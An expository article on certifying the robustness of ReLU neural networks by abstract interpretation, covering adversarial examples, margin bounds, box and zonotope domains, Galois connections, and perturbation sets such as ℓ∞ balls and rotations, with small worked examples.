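# Certifying neural-network robustness by abstract interpretation

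## What does a label-stability certificate claim?

Abstract interpretation is a theory from program analysis, the part of computer science that works out what a program can do without running it on every input. The theory replaces an infinite set of possible values with a simple shape that encloses them, such as a box, and carries that shape through the program. Since 2018, researchers have applied it to neural networks, mainly to prove that a network gives the same label to every input in some neighbourhood of a given one. Such a proof is called a label-stability certificate, or commonly a local robustness certificate.

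People want these proofs because many trained networks can be made to change their label by altering an input too slightly for a person to see or hear. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace the discovery to two groups. Biggio and co-authors showed that an attacker can evade a classifier by solving a minimisation problem to find the right perturbation. Szegedy and co-authors independently found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. Many later defences seemed to work until someone built a stronger attack or tuned an old one better. A valid certificate guarantees that no attack inside the neighbourhood can change the label, even one not yet invented.

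### Scores, layers and a very small network

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel intensities of an image, and returns a score for each possible label. Its answer is the label with the highest score. In the networks considered here, the function is a chain of layers. A typical layer first applies an affine step, which multiplies the incoming numbers by fixed weights and adds constants. It then applies an activation function, most often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In the notation of *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a layer with weight matrix W and constants b takes z to ReLU(Wz + b), and the last layer omits the ReLU. Convolutional layers, the usual kind for images, have the same form, because sliding a small filter over an image is equivalent to multiplying by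 a large matrix in which the filter's weights repeat.

Most methods in this field use the fact that ReLU networks are piecewise affine. For any fixed choice of which ReLU neurons pass their input through and which return zero, the network computes an affine function.

A network with one input x and two ReLU neurons is enough to show this. Let a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), so that a is the size of x when x is positive and b is its size when x is negative. The network, from here on the example network, has three labels with these scores:

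- label L scores 1.5, whatever the input;
- rival 1 scores a + b;
- rival 2 scores 0.25 − a + b.

At x = 0 the scores are 1.5, 0 and 0.25, and the label is L. Does it stay L for every x between −1 and 1?

### From labels to margins

Gehr, Mirman and colleagues state the general question using two sets in *AI2*, the paper that brought abstract interpretation to convolutional networks. The perturbation set X contains every changed version of the input that the certificate is to cover. The set C contains every score vector (a list of scores, one per label) in which label L has the highest score. The label is stable when every x in X gives a score vector in C. A counterexample is an x in X whose score vector falls outside C. For images, X is very often the set of all pictures in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a fixed amount ε, called the radius.

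A certificate covers one network, one input and one set around that input, and the label it certifies as stable may be wrong. Brau and colleagues point out that if the network is confidently mistaken about an image, a certificate guarantees only that it stays confidently mistaken throughout the neighbourhood. Stability can be defined mathematically, but there is no obvious way to certify correctness instead. Albarghouthi (2021) observes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that we train networks to recognise cats precisely because nobody can write down mathematically what recognising a cat entails.

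The margin of L over a rival label is the score of L minus the score of that rival. L is the label exactly when all its margins are positive, so it is stable on X exactly when the minimum of each margin over X is positive. With K labels, there are K − 1 margins to minimise. A correct, positive lower bound on each margin over X is enough to prove stability, so the exact minima are not needed.

(Some authors build correctness into the definition. Li and colleagues measure margins from the true label of the input, so that an input the network already gets wrong can have no certificate. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, compare with whatever label the network gives the original input. On correctly classified inputs the two definitions agree.)

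In the example network, the margin is 1.5 − a − b over rival 1 and 1.25 + a − b over rival 2. Both margins are affine in x on each of the intervals [−1, 0] and [0, 1]. An affine function on an interval takes its minimum at an endpoint, so it is enough to check both margins at x = −1, 0 and 1.

| x | a | b | margin over rival 1 | margin over rival 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
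| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.25 |

The true minima are 0.5 and 0.25. Both are positive, so L is stable on [−1, 1]. The table and the remark about intervals together form a complete certificate.

### Why testing cannot supply the proof

Three evaluations were enough because the network has one input and a single crease, at x = 0. Gehr and colleagues give a more realistic case. They take an image of a handwritten 8 and allow each of the 84 pixels with intensity above 1 − 0.085 to become brighter independently. If the intensities are 64-bit floating-point numbers, the perturbation set contains more than 10^1154 images. A machine that checked 10^18 images per second would need over 10^1136 seconds to check them all, so any sample that could be drawn in practice would cover a negligible share of the set.

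An attack searches more effectively. The standard one, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the input in the direction that lowers a margin and projects it back into X whenever it leaves. A counterexample proves that the label is not stable on X, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it is. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compared PGD with an exact solver on classifiers of digits and small photographs, and found that PGD missed some adversarial examples within the permitted radius. PGD was far more likely to miss when the nearest adversarial example was close to the edge of the set.

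In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) give the most direct demonstration that a strong attack can find nothing in a set that contains a counterexample. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify inputs chosen in advance and to classify other nearby inputs correctly. They then attacked the networks with PGD, using 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack, a battery of attacks. The attacks failed to find 206 of the planted counterexamples. In the two networks where the team measured the distance, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from a correctly labelled input, while the perturbation radii were 0.5 and 0.2. Because these networks were trained to have hard-to-find counterexamples, the experiment doesn't show how common such counterexamples are in ordinary networks.

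The remaining option is to compute the exact set of outputs, or the exact minimum of each margin. Once we fix whether each ReLU neuron passes or blocks its input, the problem becomes a linear program, an optimisation problem that fast algorithms can solve. But n neurons have up to 2^n combinations of passing and blocking. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) stated that the general problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. No algorithm can find one in polynomial time for all networks unless P = NP.

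The proof by Katz and colleagues had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. Katz and colleagues had the imaginary solver guess an input, but didn't show that the input can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange had it guess the pattern of passing and blocking neurons instead, which is short by construction. They also found that the problem is already hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. In *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2024) used the same kind of pattern as a short witness that a label is *not* stable, for the pixel-by-pixel radius described above.

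Even approximating the largest output of a ReLU network to within any constant factor is NP-hard, as Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*.

All of this concerns the worst case. Katz and colleagues themselves proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU neurons each, where naive enumeration would have to check 2^300 cases. Still, we shouldn't expect an exact method to be quick on every network.

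### Proof by enclosure

Abstract interpretation replaces the exact output set with a larger, simpler set that contains it. The idea can be shown on a graph with the score of L on the horizontal axis and the score of one rival label on the vertical axis. L scores higher than the rival below the diagonal and lower above it. The outputs for all of X form an irregular region, creased wherever a ReLU switches, whose exact outline is unknown. If a few arithmetic operations yield a rectangle that certainly contains this region, and the whole rectangle lies below the diagonal, then L outscores this rival on every one of the infinitely many inputs in X.

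If a corner of the rectangle lies above the diagonal, we can't tell from the rectangle alone whether a counterexample exists. The patch may cross the diagonal too, in which case there is a counterexample. Or the patch may stay below the diagonal, and the corner may be empty space that the rectangle includes outside the patch.

Gehr and colleagues give an example with four points, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and the function that sends (x₁, x₂) to (2x₁ − x₂, x₂). The claim is that the first output never drops below −2 on these points. This is true, since its lowest value is −1. The tightest box around the points lets x₁ range over [0, 2] and x₂ over [1, 3]. The box includes (0, 3), where the first output is −3, so the proof fails. But (0, 3) is not one of the four points, so it is not a counterexample. A zonotope, which here is a slanted enclosure of the same points, excludes (0, 3)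 and gives a lower bound of exactly −2, which proves the claim.

The same problem can arise in the example network. As x runs from −1 to 1, the pair (a, b) moves down one edge of a unit square to the corner at (0, 0) and then out along another, so a and b are never both positive. If an enclosure is loose enough to include a = b = 1, the margin over rival 1 at that point is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. The proof then fails because of a pair of values that no input produces, even though the statement is true.

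### Proved, refuted, unknown

A verifier is a program that tries to settle such questions. It can prove the property, refute it with a counterexample, or report that its status is unknown. The scoring of the field's annual contest suggests how researchers rank these outcomes. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce an input that demonstrates it.

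The heavy penalty protects soundness. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines a verifier as sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. For label stability, a sound verifier never certifies an input that has a counterexample in its perturbation set, and a complete one, given enough time, certifies every input that has none. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. A method that uses enclosures is sound as long as each shape contains what it is supposed to contain, but it is usually incomplete, for the reason the empty corner illustrates.

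Even when a verification method is sound, a bug in its implementation can lead it to certify false properties. When Zhou and colleagues ran established verifiers on their planted counterexamples, two of the best, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, did this. On one network, each tool, in one of its two search modes, "proved" all nine of the properties known to be false. The bug was in a software library that both tools used. The library handled average-pooling layers correctly only if their windows neither overlapped nor left gaps, and it gave no warning when they did. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

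For a whole network, researchers report certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a stated radius. This is a lower bound on the true share of inputs that are both correctly classified and stable. Attacks supply an upper bound. Suppose a network labels 95 of 100 test images correctly, a verifier certifies 70 of those, and an attack finds adversarial examples for 15 of the other 25. The true share is then between 70% and 80%, because ten images remain undecided. Exact solvers can close the gap on small networks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* reports two classifiers for which every test image received either a certificate or an adversarial example, at every radius tried.

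Where the gap remains, a low certified accuracy is hard to interpret, because the network may not be robust or the verifier may be unable to prove that it is. Li and colleagues note that small networks trained to withstand attacks often turn out to be highly robust when checked with a complete verifier, but most incomplete verifiers cannot certify much for networks trained this way.

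## What does the Galois connection guarantee, and which shapes have one?

Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed abstract interpretation in Grenoble in the 1970s to analyse ordinary programs. In *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation*, Patrick Cousot (2024) traces the idea to a 1973 summer school. Radhia Cousot watched Edsger Dijkstra prove programs correct there by inventing invariants, which are statements that hold whenever execution reaches a given point. She wanted to calculate the invariants instead, and proposed starting with intervals to keep the calculation feasible. The paper usually cited as the foundation of the theory followed in 1977.

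Abstract interpretation treats a property as the set of things that have it. In an example from Cousot (2003), the property of being an even natural number is the set {0, 2, 4, 6, …}. A property of a program is a set of states, where a state records the value of every variable. One property implies another exactly when the first set lies inside the second. So if an analyser adds extra states to the exact set, the property it computes is still true of the program, but weaker.

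Loops were the first serious obstacle. Suppose a program sets i to 1 and then adds 1 repeatedly while i is below some large constant m. An analyser that tracks an interval for i finds [1, 1], then [1, 2], then [1, 3]. It may need about m passes to reach a fixpoint, an interval that one more pass leaves unchanged. The Cousots addressed this with widening, which moves a bound that keeps changing straight to its extreme. Here the upper bound jumps to the largest integer the machine can hold, which is correct but imprecise. Further passes that use the test i < m lower the bound again, and the analyser can then conclude that i equals m when the loop ends.

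In a feedforward network, every layer passes its output only forward. Lemesle and colleagues note that there are no loops and no memory to allocate, but there are linear and non-linear operations on huge matrices. *Abstract Interpretation Frameworks* (Cousot and Cousot, 1992) names five basic choices in designing an analysis: the approximate properties, a way to compute with them, a definition of when one of them correctly describes the program, a criterion for convergence, and a method that makes the iteration terminate. A feedforward network doesn't require the last two, because the analysis ends after the last layer.

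Network verifiers also approximate for a different reason than program analysers do. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, so an automatic program analyser has to leave some questions open. For a ReLU network and a box of inputs, an exact answer is always computable in principle, and verifiers approximate to get an answer sooner.

### The Galois condition

A Galois connection relates two collections, each with a partial order. A partial order is a relation ≤ in which every a satisfies a ≤ a, a = b whenever a ≤ b and b ≤ a, and a ≤ c whenever a ≤ b and b ≤ c. Some pairs may be incomparable. The first collection consists of sets of points, ordered by inclusion ⊆. The second is the abstract domain, the family of shapes that the analyser can store, with an order written ⊑.

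The concretisation γ takes a shape a to the set γ(a) of all points in it. For the geometric shapes used here, a ⊑ b means that γ(a) ⊆ γ(b), so the smaller shape is the more precise one. (Two descriptions of the same set of points count as one shape.) The abstraction α goes the other way and takes a set S to a shape α(S) that is meant to enclose it. The pair α, γ is a Galois connection if, for every set S and every shape a,

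α(S) ⊑ a exactly when S ⊆ γ(a).

If a = α(S), the left side of this equivalence is true because every shape is below itself. The right side is then also true, so S ⊆ γ(α(S)), which means that abstraction may add points to S but never loses any.

Now let a be any shape that encloses S. The right side is then true, so α(S) ⊑ a. Thus α(S) encloses S and lies inside every other shape that does, which makes it the best enclosure of S. S has only one best enclosure, since any two would lie inside each other and so be equal.

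The abstraction also respects inclusion. If S ⊆ T, then S ⊆ γ(α(T)), and the condition gives α(S) ⊑ α(T). Cousot and Cousot remark that their earlier definition redundantly required this separately.

The same condition identifies the best rule for a layer. Let f be a layer and write f(S) for the set of outputs it produces from the points of S. An abstract transformer f# takes a shape enclosing the layer's inputs to a shape enclosing its outputs. It is sound if, for every shape a,

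f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)).

Soundness means that whatever the layer can produce from a point in a lies in f#(a). Applying the Galois condition to the set f(γ(a)) shows that soundness is equivalent to α(f(γ(a))) ⊑ f#(a). The rule α∘f∘γ is therefore sound, and no sound rule is more precise on any shape. This rule takes all the points in the shape, runs each through the layer, and encloses the results as tightly as the domain permits.

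This is a standard for judging rules that a computer can run. It is not itself a usable recipe, because γ(a) usually contains infinitely many points. Cousot says that the 1977 paper left best transformers implicit and that a 1979 paper emphasized them. In 1977 the two authors hadn't yet reached the pages on Galois connections in Garrett Birkhoff's lattice theory textbook, and they had worked with a slightly more restrictive version of the idea without knowing its name.

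### Boxes pass the test

A box a gives each coordinate i a lower bound lᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ. For a set S, let α(S) be the box whose i-th interval runs from the greatest lower bound of the i-th coordinates in S to their least upper bound. These bounds are the minimum and maximum of those coordinates when they exist. To cover every set, the domain also needs infinite bounds for unbounded sets and one extra element for the empty set.

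For boxes, the Galois condition follows from the definitions. S is contained in γ(a) exactly when every point x in S satisfies lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i. This holds exactly when each lᵢ is at or below the greatest lower bound of the i-th coordinates and each uᵢ is at or above their least upper bound, which is what α(S) ⊑ a means. Every set of points S therefore has a best box, α(S).

The best rule for a layer is also easy to compute. Take a neuron that first forms the sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + c. Over a box, the sum is smallest when each xⱼ with a positive weight is at its lower bound and each xⱼ with a negative weight is at its upper bound. The coordinates of a box vary independently, so the box contains that corner and the minimum is exact. The maximum comes from the opposite corner. For a whole layer, Lemesle and colleagues split the weight matrix W into its positive part W⁺ and its negative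 part W⁻. Then the bounds on Wx + c are

- lower: W⁺l + W⁻u + c;
- upper: W⁺u + W⁻l + c.

ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so it takes an interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. It acts on each neuron separately, so applying these two steps in sequence gives the best box for the complete layer. This takes roughly twice as much computation as running the network once, since each operation computes both a lower and an upper bound.

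### From sound layers to a sound network

Let the network N consist of layers f₁, …, f_k, and suppose each has a sound rule. Let N# apply the rules one after another. For two layers, the proof that N# is sound has two steps:

f₂(f₁(γ(a))) ⊆ f₂(γ(f₁#(a))) ⊆ γ(f₂#(f₁#(a))).

The first inclusion holds because the rule for f₁ is sound and because enlarging a layer's input set never removes outputs. The second holds because the rule for f₂, applied here to the shape f₁#(a), is sound. Repeating the argument for each further layer gives N(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(N#(a)) for the whole network. Gehr and colleagues prove this for every function built from affine steps and case distinctions, which includes ReLU and max-pooling layers.

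Now let X be the perturbation set and C the set of score vectors in which the certified label L has the highest score. Start the analysis from α(X), which contains X. If

γ(N#(α(X))) ⊆ C,

then N(X) ⊆ N(γ(α(X))) ⊆ γ(N#(α(X))) ⊆ C, and the label is stable on X. A verifier can check the condition because it involves only a single shape. It is sufficient for stability but not necessary, and the example network shows why.

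### Boxes on the example network

In the example network, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1. The affine step produces the pair (x, −x), and the best box for that is [−1, 1] for each coordinate. After the ReLU, a and b both range over [0, 1]. The last step computes the two margins:

- 1.5 − a − b is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5;
- 1.25 + a − b is at least 1.25 + 0 − 1 = 0.25.

The second bound is exact because the network produces the corner a = 0, b = 1 at x = −1. The first bound comes from the corner a = b = 1, which no input produces, so boxes fail to certify a stable label.

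Every rule in this calculation was the best box rule for its layer, so the loss must come from putting the layers together. The hidden layer g takes x to (a, b), and the next step h takes (a, b) to the first margin. The best rule for g takes [−1, 1] to the square [0, 1] × [0, 1], and the best rule for h takes that square to [−0.5, 1.5]. But the composed function h∘g is 1.5 − |x|, and the best box for its outputs on [−1, 1] is [0.5, 1.5].

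In general, composing the best rules gives α∘h∘γ∘α∘g∘γ, while the best rule for the composed function is α∘h∘g∘γ. The extra γ∘α in the middle replaces the set of values that g produces with its enclosure, so h is then applied to points that never occur. Lemesle and colleagues give an even smaller example. If x lies in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−2, 2], although the answer is always 0. The subtraction rule is exact for two numbers that vary independently, but the intervals don't record that both numbers are x.

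Using the best rule for the whole network at once would settle every question of label stability, but computing it is NP-hard. Suppose the last layer outputs the margins, and let X be a box. The lower bounds in α(N(X)) are then the exact minima of the margins, so computing them means solving the original minimisation problem. Going layer by layer keeps the computation manageable but loses precision. Later theorems address how much precision boxes must lose, even on networks designed to suit them.

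### Shapes with no best enclosure

Convex polyhedra, which in the plane are convex polygons, are richer shapes that can express any system of linear inequalities between neurons, such as a + b ≤ 1. But Cousot and Cousot point out that a sphere has no best enclosing polyhedron.

A disc in the plane also has no smallest enclosing polygon. Every corner of a polygon that contains the disc lies outside the disc, because the disc's edge is smooth. The line from a corner to the disc's centre crosses the circle at a point, and cutting the corner off along the tangent there leaves a smaller polygon that still contains the disc. This can be repeated forever. Around a disc of radius 1, the tightest square has area 4, a regular hexagon about 3.46 and a regular 12-gon about 3.22, while the disc itself has area π, about 3.14. If α(disc) existed and satisfied the Galois condition, it would have to lie inside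 every enclosing polygon, including the one made by cutting off one of its own corners, which is impossible.

For many certificates, a best polyhedron does exist. If X is a box and the network uses only ReLU, the network is affine on each of finitely many pieces of X. The exact output set is then a finite union of bounded polyhedra, and its convex hull is the smallest enclosing polyhedron. Computing the hull can be hard because the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Smooth activation functions can produce curved output sets, which may have no smallest enclosing polyhedron.

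Zonotopes lack a Galois connection for a different reason, which is visible even in the example network. A zonotope is a centre-symmetric shape in which each value is an affine function of shared noise symbols, each ranging over [−1, 1]. In the plane, zonotopes are the centre-symmetric convex polygons, together with line segments and single points.

The pairs (a, b) that the network produces form two edges of the unit square, and a convex shape that contains both edges also contains the triangle with corners (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0). The triangle is not centre-symmetric, so every enclosing zonotope must add something to it. Consider these two:

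- the square given by 0 ≤ a ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ b ≤ 1;
- the slanted parallelogram given by 0 ≤ b ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ a + b ≤ 1, whose fourth corner is (−1, 1).

A best zonotope would have to lie inside both enclosures. Their intersection is the set where a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 and a + b ≤ 1, which is exactly the triangle. A best zonotope would therefore be the triangle itself, but a triangle is not a zonotope, so there is no best one. Both enclosures are minimal, meaning that neither contains a smaller zonotope that still encloses the triangle. The mirror image of the parallelogram, with its fourth corner at (1, −1), is a third minimal enclosure.

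The choice between them decides whether the proof succeeds. Here are the lower bounds on the two margins over each shape:

| enclosure of the pairs (a, b) | margin over rival 1 | margin over rival 2 |
|---|---|---|
| square: 0 ≤ a ≤ 1, 0 ≤ b ≤ 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| parallelogram with corner (−1, 1) | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| parallelogram with corner (1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| true minimum | 0.5 | 0.25 |

All three shapes are correct enclosures, yet only the last of them certifies the label. It does so even though it includes points with a negative b, which a ReLU can never output. It fits this question because its surplus points lie where both margins are comfortably positive. If the second rival had scored 0.25 + a − b instead, the other parallelogram would have been the one to succeed. A domain without best enclosures therefore leaves a real decision to whoever designs the layer rules, and the right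 decision can depend on the property to be proved. (The actual zonotope rule for ReLU belongs with the later domains. The parallelograms here come from inspecting the true set of pairs, which a verifier doesn't have.)

Cousot and Cousot discuss what a designer can do when best enclosures are missing. One option is to allow fewer shapes. Using only boxes restores the best enclosure, but the results are much less precise than those of polyhedra. Another option is to let the analyser keep several incomparable shapes and treat them as a conjunction. In the example, the square proves the second margin positive and the first parallelogram proves the first margin positive, so together they certify the label. In general, though, the number of combinations can explode, and for a sphere there are infinitely many polyhedra to keep.

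The last option is to do without a best enclosure and choose a sound one, preferably a minimal one. The designer can fix the choice in advance in the layer rule or let it depend on how the analysis is going.

### What the certificate rests on

Certificates that use zonotopes or polyhedra are still proofs even though these shapes have no Galois connection with sets of points, because the composition proof doesn't need one. It uses only γ, which maps each shape to the set of points it contains, and the soundness of each layer rule, which is defined using γ alone. To turn the result into a certificate, the verifier also needs a starting shape that contains X, but that shape may be larger than necessary.

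Cousot and Cousot set out this weaker framework. In the version based on γ alone, the designer replaces the condition α(S) ⊑ a with S ⊆ γ(a) throughout, and the soundness theorem still holds. According to Cousot, the two of them had already used concretisation alone for polyhedra before they laid out the alternatives systematically.

Papers on neural networks describe this less uniformly. Gehr and colleagues introduce α and γ without mentioning a Galois connection. They require only that α return a shape that overapproximates the given set, and they define soundness through γ, as above. These conditions cover boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra.

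Lemesle and colleagues, describing their verifier PyRAT, first ask for a Galois connection, which they say ensures that the final shape contains all the true outputs. They add that the approach works for convex polyhedra, which do not form a complete lattice, and for zonotopes, which do not form a lattice at all, as long as each operation has a safe abstraction. A lattice is a partial order in which any two elements have a least element above both and a greatest element below both. In a complete lattice, the same holds for any collection of elements, even an infinite one. Zonotopes do not form a lattice because some pairs have no least zonotope above both. For example, the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and the point (0, 1) are both zonotopes, but a least zonotope containing them would be a best enclosure of the triangle with those three corners, and no such enclosure exists.

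The added remark is right, so the validity of PyRAT's zonotope certificates does not depend on a Galois connection. For each layer f, Lemesle and colleagues require the rule to satisfy α∘f∘γ ⊑ f#. This is equivalent to soundness under a Galois connection. Without one, it is stronger than soundness, provided that α encloses every set it is given.

In the example network, a rule can be sound and still fail the stronger requirement. Lemesle and colleagues note that no general algorithm turns an arbitrary set into a zonotope, but that one can always fall back on the tightest box. If α is that fallback, it maps the pairs (a, b) to the square. A rule that returned the parallelogram with corner (1, −1) would be sound and would certify the label. But the square doesn't lie inside the parallelogram, so the rule would fail the stronger requirement. This flaw in the formulation isn't evidence of an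 error in the tool. To check a new zonotope rule, a reader should use the definition with γ.

Cousot and Cousot prove that when α(S) is only a minimal enclosure of S, one direction of the Galois condition still holds. If α(S) ⊑ a, then a encloses S, but the converse can fail. They also show that α may not preserve inclusion, so a larger set can get an enclosure that does not contain the smaller set's enclosure.

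For example, suppose α maps the triangle above to the square. The parallelogram with corner (−1, 1) contains the triangle, and α leaves it unchanged because it is already a zonotope. The verifier's lower bound on the first margin is 0.5 over the parallelogram but only −0.5 over the smaller triangle, where the proof fails. So a zonotope verifier can in principle certify a label on one perturbation set and fail on a smaller set inside it. The certificate for the larger set still covers the smaller one, but a failure at a small radius does not by itself show that the same tool would fail at a larger one.

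When X lets every pixel vary independently within an interval, X is a box, and the verifier starts from the exact set. A zonotope can also represent this set exactly. Lemesle and colleagues give each pixel its own noise symbol and write its value as the midpoint of the interval plus half the width times that symbol. A box can't represent every set exactly. For example, about 21% of the tightest box around a disc lies outside the disc, and a proof that starts from the box can fail because of those extra points even if every later step is exact.

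## Which sets of perturbed inputs can be described, and do they match the changes that matter?

A verifier has to represent the set of perturbed inputs as a shape it can store, and any points in the shape that lie outside the set can make the proof fail. The table shows which common perturbation sets a box or a zonotope can represent exactly. Each set contains changed versions x′ of an image x. Pixel intensities in x run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the subscript i denotes one pixel.

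| set | condition on x′ | exactly a box? | exactly a zonotope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ ball of radius ε | xᵢ − ε ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + ε for every i | yes | yes |
| brightening with bound δ | xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1 where xᵢ ≥ 1 − δ, and x′ᵢ = xᵢ elsewhere | yes | yes |
| line in direction ρ with bound δ | x′ = x + tρ for some t from 0 to δ | only if ρ changes at most one pixel | yes |
| ℓ2 ball of radius ε | the squares of all the changes x′ᵢ − xᵢ add up to at most ε² | no | no |
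| rotation by α to β degrees | x′ is x rotated by some angle θ from α to β | in general no | in general no |

The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains every image whose ℓ∞ distance from the original, meaning the largest change in any single pixel, is at most ε. This set is a box. Requiring intensities to stay between 0 and 1 shortens some of its sides but leaves it a box.

Gehr and colleagues defined the brightening set after other researchers had fooled classifiers by brightening images. In their example, the input x has three pixels with intensities 0.6, 0.85 and 0.9, and δ is 0.2. Only pixels with intensities of at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 may change, and each can take any value from its current intensity up to 1. So the first pixel stays at 0.6, the second ranges over [0.85, 1] and the third over [0.9, 1]. The resulting set is a box with one side of length zero, and it can be written as the zonotope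 (0.6, 0.925 + 0.075η₁, 0.95 + 0.05η₂), where the noise symbols η₁ and η₂ range over [−1, 1].

In this set, no pixel brightens by more than δ, so the set lies inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius δ and a certificate for the ball covers it too. Each pixel can brighten independently of the others, so the set also includes images in which only one part is brighter, perhaps because a shadow covers the rest.

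The line set comes from the fast gradient sign method, an attack that computes a direction ρ in which the network is likely to fail and takes a single step along it. The line contains every image that a step of length at most δ can reach. It is a zonotope with one noise symbol, x + (δ/2)(1 + η)ρ. The tightest box around it is much larger. If x = (0.5, 0.5), ρ = (1, −1) and δ = 0.2, the line runs from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.3), but the box also contains (0.7, 0.5), which the attack can't produce.

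Gehr and colleagues used line sets to compare network defenses. Because ρ depends on the network, they tested each defended network on a different line through the same image. A certificate for a line rules out the single-step attack, but not an attack such as PGD, which can change direction at every step.

### Balls with round edges

The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance between two images, treated as points with one coordinate per pixel. With two or more pixels, an ℓ2 ball is round, so neither a box nor a zonotope matches it exactly. The tightest box around it is the ℓ∞ ball of the same radius, which fits worse as the number of pixels grows. For a digit image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, the corners of the box are √784 = 28 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

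A verifier can avoid the box when it needs to bound an affine function w·x′ + c, such as the value that a neuron in the first layer computes before its ReLU. Moving the image by a vector d changes this function by w·d. Among all the moves of length at most ε, the one pointing directly against w lowers it most, so its exact minimum over the ℓ2 ball is

w·x + c − ε‖w‖₂,

where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Over the ℓ∞ ball the minimum is w·x + c − ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. In general, an ℓp ball requires the ℓq norm of w with 1/p + 1/q = 1, which mathematicians call the dual norm.

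Suppose a neuron averages a digit image with 784 weights of 1/28 each. Then ‖w‖₂ = 1 and ‖w‖₁ = 28. The neuron's value can fall by ε over the ℓ2 ball and by 28ε over the box around it. The same formula works deeper in the network if the verifier has expressed a bound on a later neuron as an affine function of the input. (The example network has only one input, so its interval [−1, 1] is both an ℓ2 ball and an ℓ∞ ball.)

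### Rotation and the curve of images

A program that rotates an image by an angle θ computes each new pixel by turning its position back by θ and looking up that point in the original. The point usually falls between pixels, so the program mixes the intensities of the nearest ones. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, use the most common mixing rule, bilinear interpolation. It gives an original pixel the weight (1 − h)(1 − v), where h and v are its horizontal and vertical distances from the point, measured in pixel spacings. Pixels one spacing or more away horizontally or vertically get no weight.

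Every pixel of the rotated image depends on a single number, the angle θ, so the rotated versions of a digit form a curve in 784-dimensional space. The curve may have kinks where a looked-up point crosses from one square of four pixels into the next.

A simpler movement shows why a box fits such a curve badly. When one white pixel on a black background slides to the right by a fraction t of a pixel, interpolation gives its old position the intensity 1 − t and the next position the intensity t, so the two always add up to 1. The tightest box lets each intensity range over [0, 1] independently, so it also includes an image in which both positions are white and another in which both are black.

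Cutting the range of t into k equal pieces gives k boxes with sides of length 1/k. In each box, the two intensities sum to at most 1 + 1/k, which is 1.1 for ten pieces, compared with 2 for a single box. The pieces cover the whole range, so proving the label for every piece proves it for the whole movement.

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, used this approach for what they believed was the first proof of robustness to rotation with interpolation. Their verifier, DeepPoly, analysed a network with 610 hidden neurons and one image of a handwritten 3. The set allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.001 and then allowed a rotation by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees. To build each box, they ran interval arithmetic on the rotation program itself. They could also cut the angles for one box into smaller pieces, bound the pixels for each piece,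 and take the smallest box around all the results. They report four attempts:

| boxes | angle pieces per box | time to build the boxes | time to analyse the network | label proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 s | 1.9 s | no |
| 1 | 10,000 | 22.2 s | 1.8 s | no |
| 220 | 1 | 1.2 s | 5 min 51 s | no |
| 220 | 300 | 2 min 29 s | 5 min 30 s | yes |

In the second attempt, 10,000 pieces made the single box close to the tightest possible, but the proof still failed, so more careful arithmetic could not have made it succeed. The successful attempt used boxes covering half a degree each, with 66,000 angle pieces in total, and took about eight minutes for one image.

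Newer methods keep the connection between each pixel and the angle. For each pixel with intensity p(θ) they find numbers for which

aθ + b ≤ p(θ) ≤ a′θ + b′

throughout the angle range. A box is the special case a = a′ = 0. For the sliding white pixel, bounds of this kind are exact, because the two intensities are already affine in t.

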